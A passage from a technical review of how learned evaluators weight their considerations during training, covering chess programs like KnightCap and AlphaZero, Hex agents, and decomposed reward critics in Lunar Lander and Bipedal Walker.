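Baxter and colleagues plotted two of the weights over about 550 games of one repeat. Both started at zero. The bonus for castling stayed below a tenth of a pawn, and the penalty for doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour on the same file) stayed below a fiftieth. These weights are tiny compared with a queen's value of 12 pawns. But at the start, KnightCap had no way to choose between positions with equal material, and even tiny weights could rank them. A consideration can therefore decide many of the moves even if it has a very small share of the total weight.

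Judging by the pawn's weight alone, Baxter and colleagues' chess program seems to have added positional knowledge without replacing material. They normally fixed the pawn at 1 to make the other weights easy to read, but when they let it vary, it fell by less than 7 per cent in 1,764 games.

KnightCap's progress also depended on its starting weights. When every weight began at the value of a pawn, its rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games, and that was the best of three attempts. Learning the value of a rare feature could also take a very long time. For example, the programmers' hand-set weights gave a very high value to an unstoppable pawn, but this feature may rarely appear in the leaves of the search tree. A low learned weight may therefore mean only that the feature seldom came up.

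The choice of opponents also had a large effect. A version that trained against itself for 600 games scored only 11 per cent against the version trained online. Baxter and colleagues point out that a deterministic program tends to repeat much the same game when it plays itself. Smith's program avoided this by choosing at random among equally good moves. Smith also reports that Cilkchess, a program of grandmaster strength, learned more than 200 positional weights by self-play and scored about 61 per cent against its own hand-tuned version. So varied games are probably essential, but they don't seem to have to come from strong human opponents.

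### Overlapping and missing terms

Samuel's list included total mobility, which counts the squares a side can move to; denial of occupancy, which counts those where the moving piece could be captured without an exchange; and undenied mobility, which is the first minus the second. With all three in the polynomial, coefficients of 4, −4 and 0 would give every position the same score as coefficients of 0, 0 and 4, so the program would play the same moves. Yet undenied mobility seems to count for nothing under the first set of coefficients and to be all that counts under the second. With enough data, a regression can separate terms that correlate at 0.9, but no amount of data can separate these three, because any two of them determine the third.

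Samuel knew that his list of evaluation terms was redundant, and he included one term twice, as "exchange" and "recapture", to see how much the timing of replacements mattered. After 42 games, his list of discarded terms included exchange but not recapture. An identical copy of the discarded term was therefore still available, so anyone reading the list of discarded terms would wrongly think that the program had tried and rejected that consideration.

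The same thing happened to Smith's piece values when he added terms for how far a pawn had advanced and how close the other pieces were to the centre. A queen on the board always receives a location bonus, so adding a fixed amount to all its location bonuses and subtracting that amount from its piece value leaves the evaluation unchanged. The table gives values in pawns, averaged over several runs. In the last column, each piece's value includes its average location bonus, weighted by how often pieces stood in each place during training.

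| Piece | Material terms only | Piece coefficient with location terms present | Piece coefficient plus average location bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Bishop | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Rook | 5.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Queen | 11.5 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Judging by the piece coefficients alone, the queen lost more than half its value once the evaluator took location into account. Most of that drop came from value shifting between the piece and location terms. The queen's location bonuses were all positive, while 98 per cent of pawns stood on ranks where the bonus was negative, so the pawn's coefficient was a poor unit of measurement. These figures compare finished evaluators, but the same shift could occur between two checkpoints and look like a decline in the value of material.

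Adding up the right terms solves the problem only if one knows which terms those are. KnightCap's small castling bonus is a poor guide to how strongly the program favoured castling, because another term could also encourage the move. Smith notes that the program's learned table for rooks heavily penalised leaving them on their starting squares, which Baxter and colleagues took to be a way of encouraging castling.

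When an evaluation function has no term for a feature, its other terms have to account for that feature. In the material-only program, the value of a pawn had to include its average prospects of becoming a queen, because no other term could represent them. That single value was an average over very different pawns. Once Smith added terms for advancement, a pawn one step from promotion was worth nearly three times as much as one on its starting square.

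Even random values can partly make up for a missing evaluation term. In another experiment, Smith gave the program a separate value for each piece on each square, and in one test he set these location values to random numbers. The program with random values scored 71 per cent against one that used only the same piece values. A likely reason is that a player with more moves to choose from has a better chance of finding one with a high random score, so the random values reward mobility, which the evaluator had no term for. Smith therefore recommends testing a new term against a random one of the same size. His learned location values passed this test, scoring 93 per cent against the random ones, compared with 97 per cent against no location values.

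## AlphaZero: material first, king safety and mobility later

Samuel could print out his program's coefficients, but AlphaZero's value function is a deep network with no separate terms for material or mobility. McGrath and colleagues therefore used the hand-written terms of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. At each checkpoint, they fitted a weighted sum of those terms to the network's evaluations.

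### The value head and self-play

AlphaZero's network takes in the current position and the seven before it, and passes them through 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, 256 for every square of the board. Two small groups of layers, called heads, process the last block's output. The policy head gives each possible move a probability. The value head gives a number v between −1, a certain loss for the player to move, and 1, a certain win. If a draw counts as half a point, a value of 0.5 means an expected score of 75 per cent.

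Before each move in self-play, the program runs 800 simulations, exploring continuations that the policy head rates highly and evaluating them with the value head. It stores the latest million positions from these games. Each training step draws 4,096 of them and adjusts the parameters to move the value towards the game's result and the policy towards the moves that the search rated highly. Self-play switches to the newest network every thousand steps, so the games, which are random at first, improve as the network does.

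The value head also affects how games end. In 80 per cent of games, the program resigned as soon as its expected score fell to 5 per cent or less (a value of −0.9). If the value head overrated material, the program could therefore have resigned positions it might have saved, and training on those losses could have reinforced the error. The other 20 per cent of games were played out, which would have provided some correction.

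### Fitting Stockfish's terms to the value

Stockfish 8 has a function for each of its considerations. Each function returns the difference between the two sides, adjusted for how far the game has progressed. McGrath and colleagues used six of them: material, imbalance, threats, king safety, mobility and space. They divided each by its standard deviation and, at every checkpoint they tested, fitted

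predicted v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

where c₁ to c₆ are the six terms and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the value head itself does. With a weight of 0.5 on material, an advantage of one standard deviation in an otherwise level position gives tanh(0.5), or 0.46. If the sum already stands at 1.5, the same advantage raises the predicted value only from 0.91 to 0.96. A weight therefore has its full effect only in positions that are still undecided.

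The fit minimised the average absolute difference between the predicted value and the real one. McGrath and colleagues also tried minimising squared differences, but this consistently gave piece weights that were too low.

The fit used the same 100,000 positions from human games at every checkpoint, with another 30,000 for testing, so any change in the fitted weights must come from the network. But AlphaZero never trained on human games, so some of these positions may be unlike any in an early checkpoint's training data.

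### When each weight rises

McGrath and colleagues analysed the weights for a preprint in 2021 and again for a journal article in 2022. For the article, they used three training runs from different random starting points and added confidence intervals.

| Term | What Stockfish's function measures | 2021 preprint | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces, with some adjustment for position | In use from 16,000 steps | Differs from zero at 2,000 |
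| King safety | Attackers near the king, pawn shelter | In use from 32,000 | Differs from zero after 8,000, rises substantially from 32,000 |
| Threats | Attacks on pieces, such as undefended ones | As for king safety | As for king safety |
| Mobility | Squares that the pieces attack | As for king safety | As for king safety |
| Space | Safe central squares for knights and bishops | Late, with a low weight | Differs from zero at 2,000 |
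| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops | Slightly negative, negligible | Slight at 32,000, then about zero |

The two versions give the same main sequence but differ about space, which the preprint places late in training and the article places at the very beginning. These accounts are largely compatible, because the preprint describes when a weight became noticeable, while the article also reports when it became statistically distinguishable from zero. Even a tiny weight can pass that statistical test if it is similar across runs. By the same test, king safety, threats and mobility also had some weight well before 32,000 steps. All the reported dates are doublings of earlier ones, so they probably mark the first checkpoint examined after a change, not the change itself.

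In a separate regression, McGrath and colleagues predicted the value from piece counts alone, using only positions where the two sides had different pieces. They divided each piece's weight by the pawn's, and after 128,000 steps the resulting values were close to the textbook ones. As in Smith's material-only program, each value includes whatever usually comes with the piece, such as a queen's mobility. The values may have settled partly because the size of the training steps fell to a tenth at 100,000 steps, which would have slowed later changes throughout the network.

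The exact timing depends on such settings. McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero would have taken up standard openings earlier or later if new networks had taken over the playing at a different rate. The order of the considerations seems more reliable, since it comes from three runs. But some preferences varied between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four runs ended up strongly preferring one reply for Black, and the other two strongly preferred another.

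### Whether material lost weight or only gained company

McGrath and colleagues write that the network largely learned the importance of material between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and then refined it. This leaves open whether material's weight later fell, but two descriptions of the preprint's chart include a fall. ChessBase (2021), whose database supplied the positions, wrote in an article on the study that material "decreases in importance later in training" as king safety and other concepts rise. Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, writes that material's weight rose, levelled off and then fell.

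The chart plots each weight directly rather than as a share of a total, so a rise in the other weights would not by itself lower material's line. Growing confidence in the value head would not explain the fall either, because it would push all the weights up together. Material therefore seems to have lost some of its own weight, in addition to being joined by other considerations. But neither description gives the size of the fall or suggests that material stopped mattering. The piece values also settled into sensible ratios late in training, which would be strange if the value estimate no longer depended on the pieces.

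Even a real fall in the weight of material might not mean that the network assigned less value to pieces. Suppose White has just lost a queen and can take Black's queen on the next move. Stockfish's material term puts White a whole queen behind, although the position is about level. Once the network learns to account for the recapture, its value estimate stops following the material count in such positions, and the fitted weight drops even if the network assigns a queen as much value as before.

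Some evidence suggests that the network does learn this. McGrath and colleagues predicted Stockfish's total score from the activations of the finished network and looked at the largest errors. In all 12 cases where the prediction was far more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that this is because Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its evaluation can ignore the recapture, while AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for what comes next.

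It isn't clear how much of the fall this explains. The threats term should account for part of the effect, and a fit based on absolute differences gives less influence to a few extreme positions. Repeating the regression on quiet positions, with no capture pending, would show how much of the fall remains.

### What the layers contain

McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to find out which concepts could be read from the network's activations. They used the terms from Stockfish and 116 more that they programmed themselves, such as whether a side can capture the opponent's queen. Each probe was a linear formula that predicted one concept from the 16,384 activations of one block at one checkpoint, with a penalty that pushed most of its coefficients to zero. For concepts with a range of values, the score was

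r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the concept's average)

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. They plotted the scores on a grid for each concept, with training steps along one side and blocks along the other, and called the results what-when-where plots. The plots include two useful controls. Probes on the raw input show what is readable before the network does anything, and probes on the untrained network show what random layers add.

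Early in training, probes could barely read Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's network. Their r² began to climb after 16,000 steps, and by 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth block onwards. Many other concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar plots. The weights of king safety, threats and mobility in the value regression also rose around this time. In Xun's language models, by contrast, probes could read a variable long before the models' answers tracked it.

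The shared timing is weak evidence that the network used what the probes found, because much else changed in the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, for example, the policy went from giving all opening moves similar probabilities to favouring the standard ones. One of these, moving the king's pawn two squares, became common within a span of about 10,000 steps.

Where a concept appears in the network can be more informative than when it appears. Imbalance was readable in early blocks but not in the last one, which is the only block the value head reads. This is consistent with imbalance's weight of about zero. The network may still use some of what the imbalance term covers, such as the advantage of having both bishops. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a 2026 study of a different chess network, notes that in AlphaZero's plots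 this concept is clearest in the middle and late blocks, very late in training.

Threats and Stockfish's material score also became harder to decode from the later blocks of well-trained networks. McGrath and colleagues infer that these concepts are probably intermediate steps that do not feed directly into the policy or the value. Yet both had clear weights in the value regression. These findings are compatible because the value can rise and fall with Stockfish's material score even if the last block contains only quantities derived from it. A large regression weight therefore does not show that the value head uses anything resembling the term as an input.

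After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the network's later blocks, whereas in the trained network a simple difference in textbook piece values became easier to read with depth. The network may have kept track of which side was ahead in material but come to adjust the piece values differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's score would then be a poorer measure of how AlphaZero evaluated material, which would also lower the score's fitted weight.

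### Kramnik's comparison of the games

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the study, assessed the same stretch of training by reviewing games between neighbouring checkpoints, 100 from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before he saw the other results, so the regression weights could not have influenced him.

The version at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought that the earlier version had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while the later one valued material soundly. The version at 64,000 steps then beat the one at 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and 1 loss. He thought these two differed mainly in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated attacks on its own king, including those involving long-term material sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks.

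The version at 128,000 steps played 100 games against the version at 64,000. It won 52, drew 20 and lost 8, according to the journal article, but these figures add up to only 80 games. Kramnik found that the later version was much better at telling which attacks would succeed. When its opponent sacrificed material, it sometimes took the material, defended well and won with the extra pieces.

His account supports the order in the regression and also describes how the program treated material. By 64,000 steps, the program would give up pieces for an attack, so other considerations could outweigh material. By 128,000 steps, it was also taking advantage of opponents who did so unwisely. This looks more like learning when material matters than steadily giving it less weight, but the regression cannot distinguish the two because it has only one weight for material at each checkpoint.

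Still, Kramnik was judging the whole program's play, which depended on the policy and presumably the search as well as the value head. A stronger player will also do better at most things, and Kramnik remarked that the version at 64,000 steps seemed somewhat stronger in every respect.

He also had the impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had checkpoints play each other in 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. Training from 32,000 to 64,000 steps added 365 rating points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones, a difference of 22. Training from 64,000 to 128,000 steps added 152 and 123, a difference of 29. If the games were independent, the standard errors of these differences would be about 18 and 12 points, so the first could easily be chance and the second is suggestive at best. McGrath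 and colleagues call the result circumstantial evidence.

### Other explanations for the order

Growing confidence cannot explain why one weight falls while others rise, but it could explain part of the early sequence. An untrained value head gives no concept a reliable weight. Suppose the network had always given king safety a fifth of the weight it gave material. When the weight of material was 0.05, the weight of king safety would have been 0.01, too small to notice. When material reached 1, king safety would have reached 0.2 and seemed to emerge later, even though the ratio had never changed. Plotting that ratio, with its margin of error, would show whether king safety really came late.

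Improvements in the policy could also produce this order, since a player that cannot conduct an attack rarely punishes an exposed king. A low weight on king safety at 16,000 steps may therefore have been roughly correct for games at that level. One could test this by having each checkpoint play many games from the same positions and regressing the actual results on the same six terms. If king safety affected the results before it affected the value estimate, the evaluator was lagging behind the policy's play.

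The six terms also leave out Stockfish's separate functions for pawn structure and passed pawns, so the fitted weights may include some of their influence. Sampling error is a minor concern with 100,000 positions, but one weight per term misses interactions, such as the greater danger to an exposed king while the queens are still on the board. Neither version's main text reports how closely the six-term formula matched the value at each checkpoint, so it is hard to judge how much of the evaluator the chart describes.

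None of this work edited a position to see how the value changed. One could move a pawn away from the king's shelter and compare the network's values for the original and edited boards at every checkpoint. The edit would keep material constant, but it would also change mobility and space, and the edited board would no longer follow from the seven earlier positions in the network's input. Even so, if the value's response to the same edit grew during training, that would be better evidence of reliance on king safety than a growing regression weight.

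### Concepts in the game of Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the behavioural tests that the chess study lacked. The researchers examined 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They chose nine patterns that human players learn from books and guides. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

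Lovering and colleagues trained probes to detect each pattern, and subtracted from their accuracy the accuracy of probes on boards with scrambled cells. They also built 100 boards per pattern to test whether the agent could use it. On these boards the opponent attacked the pattern, and the agent won if it gave the right replies and lost otherwise.

The agent began to pass the behavioural tests about halfway through training, before the probes began to improve. It also passed them using search before its policy network could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the patterns first and that the network learned them by imitating the search. The exact order is somewhat uncertain, because they counted a measure as improving once it rose 5 per cent above its starting level, and test scores and probe accuracy may not be comparable on that scale.

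If chess works the same way, what Kramnik saw in the games could have appeared in the search before it reached the value head. The Hex study did not test this, because it measured moves and internal activations but not how much any pattern counted in the value. It also did not check whether an agent that failed to recognise a pattern on a given board then made a mistake there. Because every attacked pattern was close to completing a winning chain, an agent might have passed many of the tests by generally blocking the opponent's chain.

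One kind of knowledge, about dead cells, remained weak to the end of training. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, so a move there is wasted. The finished agent still made such moves in a quarter of the tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that this may be because a wasted move carries no penalty when it doesn't change who wins. More training would not necessarily help in such a case, because the reward does little to teach the network the consideration, however important human players find it.

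### More recent chess networks

Later studies have mostly taken finished chess networks apart and have not followed a value function through training. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reuses the Stockfish 8 terms to compare the layers of one network. It derives a set of move probabilities from each layer and calculates how much each term would change on average if the network chose its moves that way:

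average change = sum over moves of (probability of the move) × (term after the move − term before it)

A layer that favours king safety gives high probability to moves that make the king safer. The same calculation would work on a series of checkpoints and would avoid the problem of the value head's growing confidence, although sharper move probabilities could also enlarge the changes. But it measures the network's move probabilities, not its estimate of a position's value.

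*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) starts from the network's internal features instead of a list of chess terms. Three human players rated how consistently each feature responded and how complex it was, and the study sorted features into categories including threats to capture, piece movement and value. This approach could reveal considerations that nobody thought to include in a regression, but features from a finished network don't show what came before them in training.

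*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying a machine through human concepts biases what researchers can find, and it looks for knowledge in AlphaZero that lies outside human chess. If such knowledge came to influence the value estimate late in training, the six-term regression, which uses only human concepts, would either miss it or attribute it to terms like mobility.

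The choice of positions in a regression matters as much as the choice of terms. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network with 270 million parameters that plays ordinary chess without search at a rating of 2750, which is grandmaster strength. Its play drops to near amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces move the same way but those behind the pawns start in shuffled places. Material, mobility and king safety matter in both games, so much of the network's strength probably depended on familiar arrangements of pieces. A regression on positions from ordinary games, like the one on AlphaZero, could easily include the effect of familiarity in the weights of the standard chess terms, because familiar arrangements and sound positions occur together.

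## Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker: one value estimate for each part of the reward

The six considerations used in the regression on AlphaZero's value had to come from another chess program. In many simulated tasks, the designer has already defined the considerations, because the reward is a sum of named parts. A critic with a separate output for each part then needs no regression.

### Why the value splits when the reward does

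These methods mostly use the action-value function Q(s, a), which is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of m components, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ. Then

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ)]

= w₁E[Σₜ γᵗR₁] + … + wₘE[Σₜ γᵗRₘ] = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

where E is the average over everything that may follow. This extends the earlier split of V(s) into landing and fuel to any number of weighted parts. Each component can be as complicated as the designer likes, as long as the reward adds them up. The weights w₁ to wₘ are the designer's own and normally stay fixed, so what changes during training is the estimates Q₁ to Qₘ.

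The split holds only if every Qᵢ describes the same policy, and some early versions broke this condition. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward. A central arbitrator adds up their Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum. The agent reaches the best overall policy if the subagents learn from the actions it actually takes, a rule called Sarsa, but not if each subagent learns as if it would choose all the later actions itself. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) analyses one result of the second rule, states called attractors, where the agent stays put because each part's Q-values assume that it will choose all the later actions.

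*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) describes an agent that got stuck in this way. It used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, a 2017 design in which each component estimates value as if all later actions will maximize that component's reward alone. In a small grid world, the agent reached the cell below a treasure, walked into the wall beside it and stayed there until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold component gave a high value to every other move, after which the agent could in theory still fetch some gold. The treasure component gave waiting only a slightly lower value than taking the treasure, since the agent could in theory still take it later. The sum therefore combined rewards from two different plans, one to fetch gold and one to take the treasure.

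They fixed this by finding the action with the highest total value and updating every component as if the agent would take that action. They proved that the components then converge to their correct values if they are stored in a table. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in the grid world the learned components came very close to the exact values.

Sarsa has a milder problem. Its estimates include the effects of random moves the agent makes to explore during training, even if the finished agent no longer makes them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained on a strategy game where it lost points for damaging friendly units. The finished agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. Yet its estimates for friendly damage were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, because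 they still included the harm that later exploratory moves would do.

### SAC-D

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actions that vary continuously, such as engine power. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which a critic estimates Q, the policy shifts towards actions with a higher Q, and a bonus for randomness keeps the agent exploring. The new version, SAC-D, treats the bonus as another reward component. It gives the critic one output per component and trains each output on its own part of the reward. The policy then shifts towards actions for which the sum of the outputs is higher.

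This simple method did clearly worse than ordinary SAC, so the team made two changes. SAC trains two copies of the critic and uses the lower estimate, because a policy trained to maximize the estimates tends to favor actions whose estimates are too high. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately overcorrects. If one copy predicts 5 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 2 and 4, both totals are 6, but the lower estimates for each component add up to only 3. SAC-D instead takes all its components from the copy with the lower total.

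The other change, a method called CAGrad, reweights the components' training gradients so that a component with very large errors can't dominate the rest. With both changes, SAC-D slightly outscored SAC over eight simulated tasks. It was also much slower: on one task it ran 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC.

### Measuring influence on the action

The size of a component's value does not tell us how much the component affects what the agent does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore defined a measure they call influence. Ideally one would train an agent with and without the component and compare the actions, but that is far too expensive to repeat throughout training. They use the slope of Q at the action the policy currently prefers, written ā. The gradient ∇Q gives the direction in which a small change of action would raise Q fastest, and how fast. If Q₋ᵢ is the total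 without component i, then

influence of i = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

where λ is a step size and the double bars mean length. Since Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, this is simply λ‖wᵢ∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖, the steepness of the component's own estimate. Dividing by the sum over all components gives its fractional influence.

Suppose a spacecraft is certain to land whatever it does in the next moment, and has to choose an engine power a between 0 and 1. Its critic estimates

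Q_landing = 100, Q_position = 10 − 20(a − 0.6)², Q_fuel = −4a

The total is highest at a = 0.5.

| Component | Value at a = 0.5 | Slope at a = 0.5 | Fractional influence | Best power without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Position | 9.8 | +4 | 50% | 0 |
| Fuel | −2 | −4 | 50% | 0.6 |

Landing supplies 100 of the 107.8 points, but every engine power earns those points equally, so removing them would not change which power the agent chooses at this moment. A chart of component values would still make landing look like the main consideration.

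The table also shows a weakness of the measure. Position and fuel have equal influence, yet removing position changes the best power by 0.5 and removing fuel changes it by only 0.1. The slope describes the effect of a small step from the current action, not how much the agent would eventually change its action.

The equal shares also have a mathematical explanation. Where the total value estimate peaks, the slopes of its components must cancel, so no component can have more than half the influence unless the best action lies at a limit, such as full power. Early in training, the policy may be far from any peak, and one component can then have nearly all the influence. The shares are therefore likely to even out somewhat as the policy moves toward a peak, even if the critic's estimates stay the same.

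### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft in the middle of a landing zone using little fuel. It gets a reward for landing and penalties for crashing and for using the main or side engines. It also gets smaller rewards for progress along the way, called shaping rewards, which encourage it to approach the pad, slow down, stay upright and touch the ground with each leg.

The designer wants a landing, and the shaping rewards are for being close, slow and upright, which usually comes before one. In this report's terms, these conditions are proxies that the designer chose to reward.

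MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each reward component's fractional influence during training, averaged over 10 trials. The crash component had a large influence at the start, then declined. The landing reward had almost no influence in the earliest part of training. Position, angle and velocity kept a large share of the influence to the end, which the team thought might mean the agent relied too much on shaping rewards. Several other components never had much influence, so they may have been unnecessary.

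The fall in crashing's share may reflect safer flying rather than a crude consideration giving way. The penalty for a crash stayed the same throughout. Once an agent can fly, all the actions close to its preferred one carry about the same small risk of a crash, so the slope goes flat, as it does for landing in the table. The agent may still respond to danger as strongly as before. Measuring the influence of crashing at every checkpoint on one fixed set of dangerous states would test this.

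The landing reward's slow start has a similar explanation. An agent that has hardly ever landed has too little data to show which actions make a landing more likely.

The persistence of the shaping rewards has some independent support. Juozapaitis and colleagues had already trained agents on Lunar Lander with other algorithms and only four actions. They looked only at finished agents, and explained an agent's preference for one action over another by the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If an action gains 5 points on velocity, 3 on distance and 1 on crashing but loses 6 on fuel, velocity and distance are enough to explain the choice. Near the landing pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should matter most, the explanation consisted of velocity and distance to the pad. The same was generally true at other decision points.

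The agents may still have learned the right thing. They landed safely and consistently, and a correct value function might look much the same. A change in engine power alters speed and position immediately, while its effect on the landing is uncertain and far off. Both teams also used a discount of 0.99 per step, so a reward of 100 that arrives a hundred steps later counts for only about 37.

The designer put these proxies into the reward, so an accurate critic has to keep predicting them for as long as the reward includes them, however much it trains. The essay grader described earlier is different because nobody chose to reward length, and a better grader might in principle stop rewarding it. To find out whether a lander relies too much on shaping, one could start it where the quickest way to the pad ends in a crash, or set the shaping weights to zero late in training and see whether it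 still lands.

### Bipedal Walker

Bipedal Walker is a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. It receives a large penalty for falling and small penalties for effort and head movement. The Hardcore version adds obstacles and pits.

A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it walks. MacGlashan and colleagues found that early in training, the penalty for falling had much more influence than the reward for progress. The critic's estimate of future progress was close to zero, and so was the actual progress, because the robot had learned to stand still. As the robot improved, the reward for progress came to have more influence than the penalty for falling.

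The influence of each part of the reward varies a good deal around the average. On one run by a trained agent, progress mattered more than falling almost everywhere, but falling mattered more when the robot was about to drop into a pit and when it got stuck. When it was stuck, the robot stood still rather than risk a fall.

The team suspected that the early fear of falling was stopping the robot from exploring, and they tested this by changing the reward. They set the weight on falling to 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, along the curve

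w_failure(t) = tanh(β(t − τ))

where t counts training steps, τ is a short delay before the rise begins and β sets its speed. Progress now had the larger influence from early on. Over 10 trials, robots trained on this schedule made significantly more forward progress in the first 200,000 steps than robots with a constant weight.

This is better evidence than the influence curves alone, because the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed as they predicted. But giving falling less weight should make a robot take more risks straight away, whether or not it has learned to walk better. The comparison also measured progress rather than the total reward.

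MacGlashan and colleagues write that the penalty's weight was close to 1 after a million steps, but their printed values of τ = 100 and β = 0.0004 would bring it there in about 10,000. If the million-step figure is right, the penalty was probably still reduced throughout the comparison. The constant-weight agents eventually learned good policies, so the schedule helped a robot leave an early strategy sooner, but it would have left eventually without the schedule.

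In this case, an easily learned consideration keeps the agent from getting the experience it needs to learn a harder one. This makes the case useful for thinking about proxies, even though falling isn't a proxy here, because the designers want the robot to stay up.

### Errors in the components and the cues behind them

The parts of a critic's estimate can be wrong even when they add up exactly to the total. A crash can only lose points, but after the lander had learned to land, its estimate for crashing sometimes rose above zero. The problem was worst when the team shortened the critic's memory of past experience. They fixed it by penalising positive estimates and capping the training targets at zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for penalties in their hybrid-architecture agent. Early in training, the optimiser had pushed some estimates slightly above zero, and later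 updates built on those estimates and increased the error. Both errors would have been much harder to spot if the agents had estimated only the total reward.

Another error came from the inputs. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations stay the same during that time. The critic therefore couldn't predict how soon the reward would come, and its estimate for landing became flat. MacGlashan and colleagues added an input that counted the time since the craft stopped moving, and the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

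They found this because the prediction was visibly wrong. If the critic had used a misleading cue that worked throughout training, the landing estimate would have looked accurate. For example, if the pad always lay between two flags, the landing output could learn to respond to the flags and ignore the ground. Every chart of the components would still show the same curve, labeled "landing". The charts therefore don't reveal a proxy inside a component, such as length inside the "helpfulness" output mentioned earlier.

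Anderson and colleagues tried to find out what the estimate for each reward component depended on. They changed one property of the game state at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health, and measured how much each estimate moved. They displayed the results as maps of the game. In a study with 124 people who were not AI experts, only those who saw both the maps and the component values described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither. All eight people who noticed the agent's exaggerated aversion to hurting its friends had seen the component values. Because the maps come from interventions on the input, they give some evidence of what the estimates rely on, but the study used them to explain a finished agent, not to follow one through training.

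*SLAC* (2025), which trains real robots, prevents part of the problem by limiting each reward component's estimate to the parts of the action that can affect that component. The estimate then can't learn spurious links with the other parts of the action, but it could still learn to rely on a false cue in the scene.

MacGlashan and colleagues list further limits. The method needs a reward with several components, and they studied only rewards that are the sum of their components. The estimates describe one policy, so recalculating them with different weights does not show what an agent would do after retraining with those weights. Influence also requires a Q-function, which many algorithms do not learn. The first requirement rules out most reward models trained on human preferences, because a preference label records only which answer was better, not why.

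A reward is easier to split when it is written as code. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward function so that it returns each part separately, with a short name.

### Decomposed critics in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses decomposed critics mostly to control or improve training, and less often to watch what an agent learns. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component's Q-value by a number that the developer can change even after training. A negative number turns a reward into a punishment. This lets the developer quickly control a trained agent, but the component values come from the old policy and may be wrong for the new one.

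*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic one output for every reward term and computes a separate policy update from each. If the update for a secondary aim, such as saving energy, conflicts with the main task, the method removes the conflicting part. On 13 simulated robot tasks it beat the standard algorithm by an average of 4.6 per cent, and by more where the terms conflicted more. The paper also reports that as objectives were added, the standard algorithm tended to settle on a policy that served one term and neglected the others. The total reward can keep rising while this happens, so it can be detected only by checking the terms separately.

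Several comparisons favour separate estimates, but most also changed other things. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a robot arm's critic into one output for the task and one for grasping. Their system had a 90 per cent success rate at picking up and placing a banana, compared with 60 per cent for an earlier system, but they had also redesigned how the arm and gripper learn together.

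*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared a humanoid robot that had separate critics for walking and reaching with one that had a single critic. When standing, the robot with separate critics reached its targets 3.5 times faster. However, the test held the robots' fingers open, and the single-critic robot had trained with control of its fingers. When it could move them again, the gap shrank to 1.3 times. Yardımcı does not attribute the remaining gap to the critics, because each robot was trained only once and the two differed in several other ways.

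*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison within one system. It trained image generators on three rewards at once, and a separate output for each reward gave better results on all three than a single shared output.

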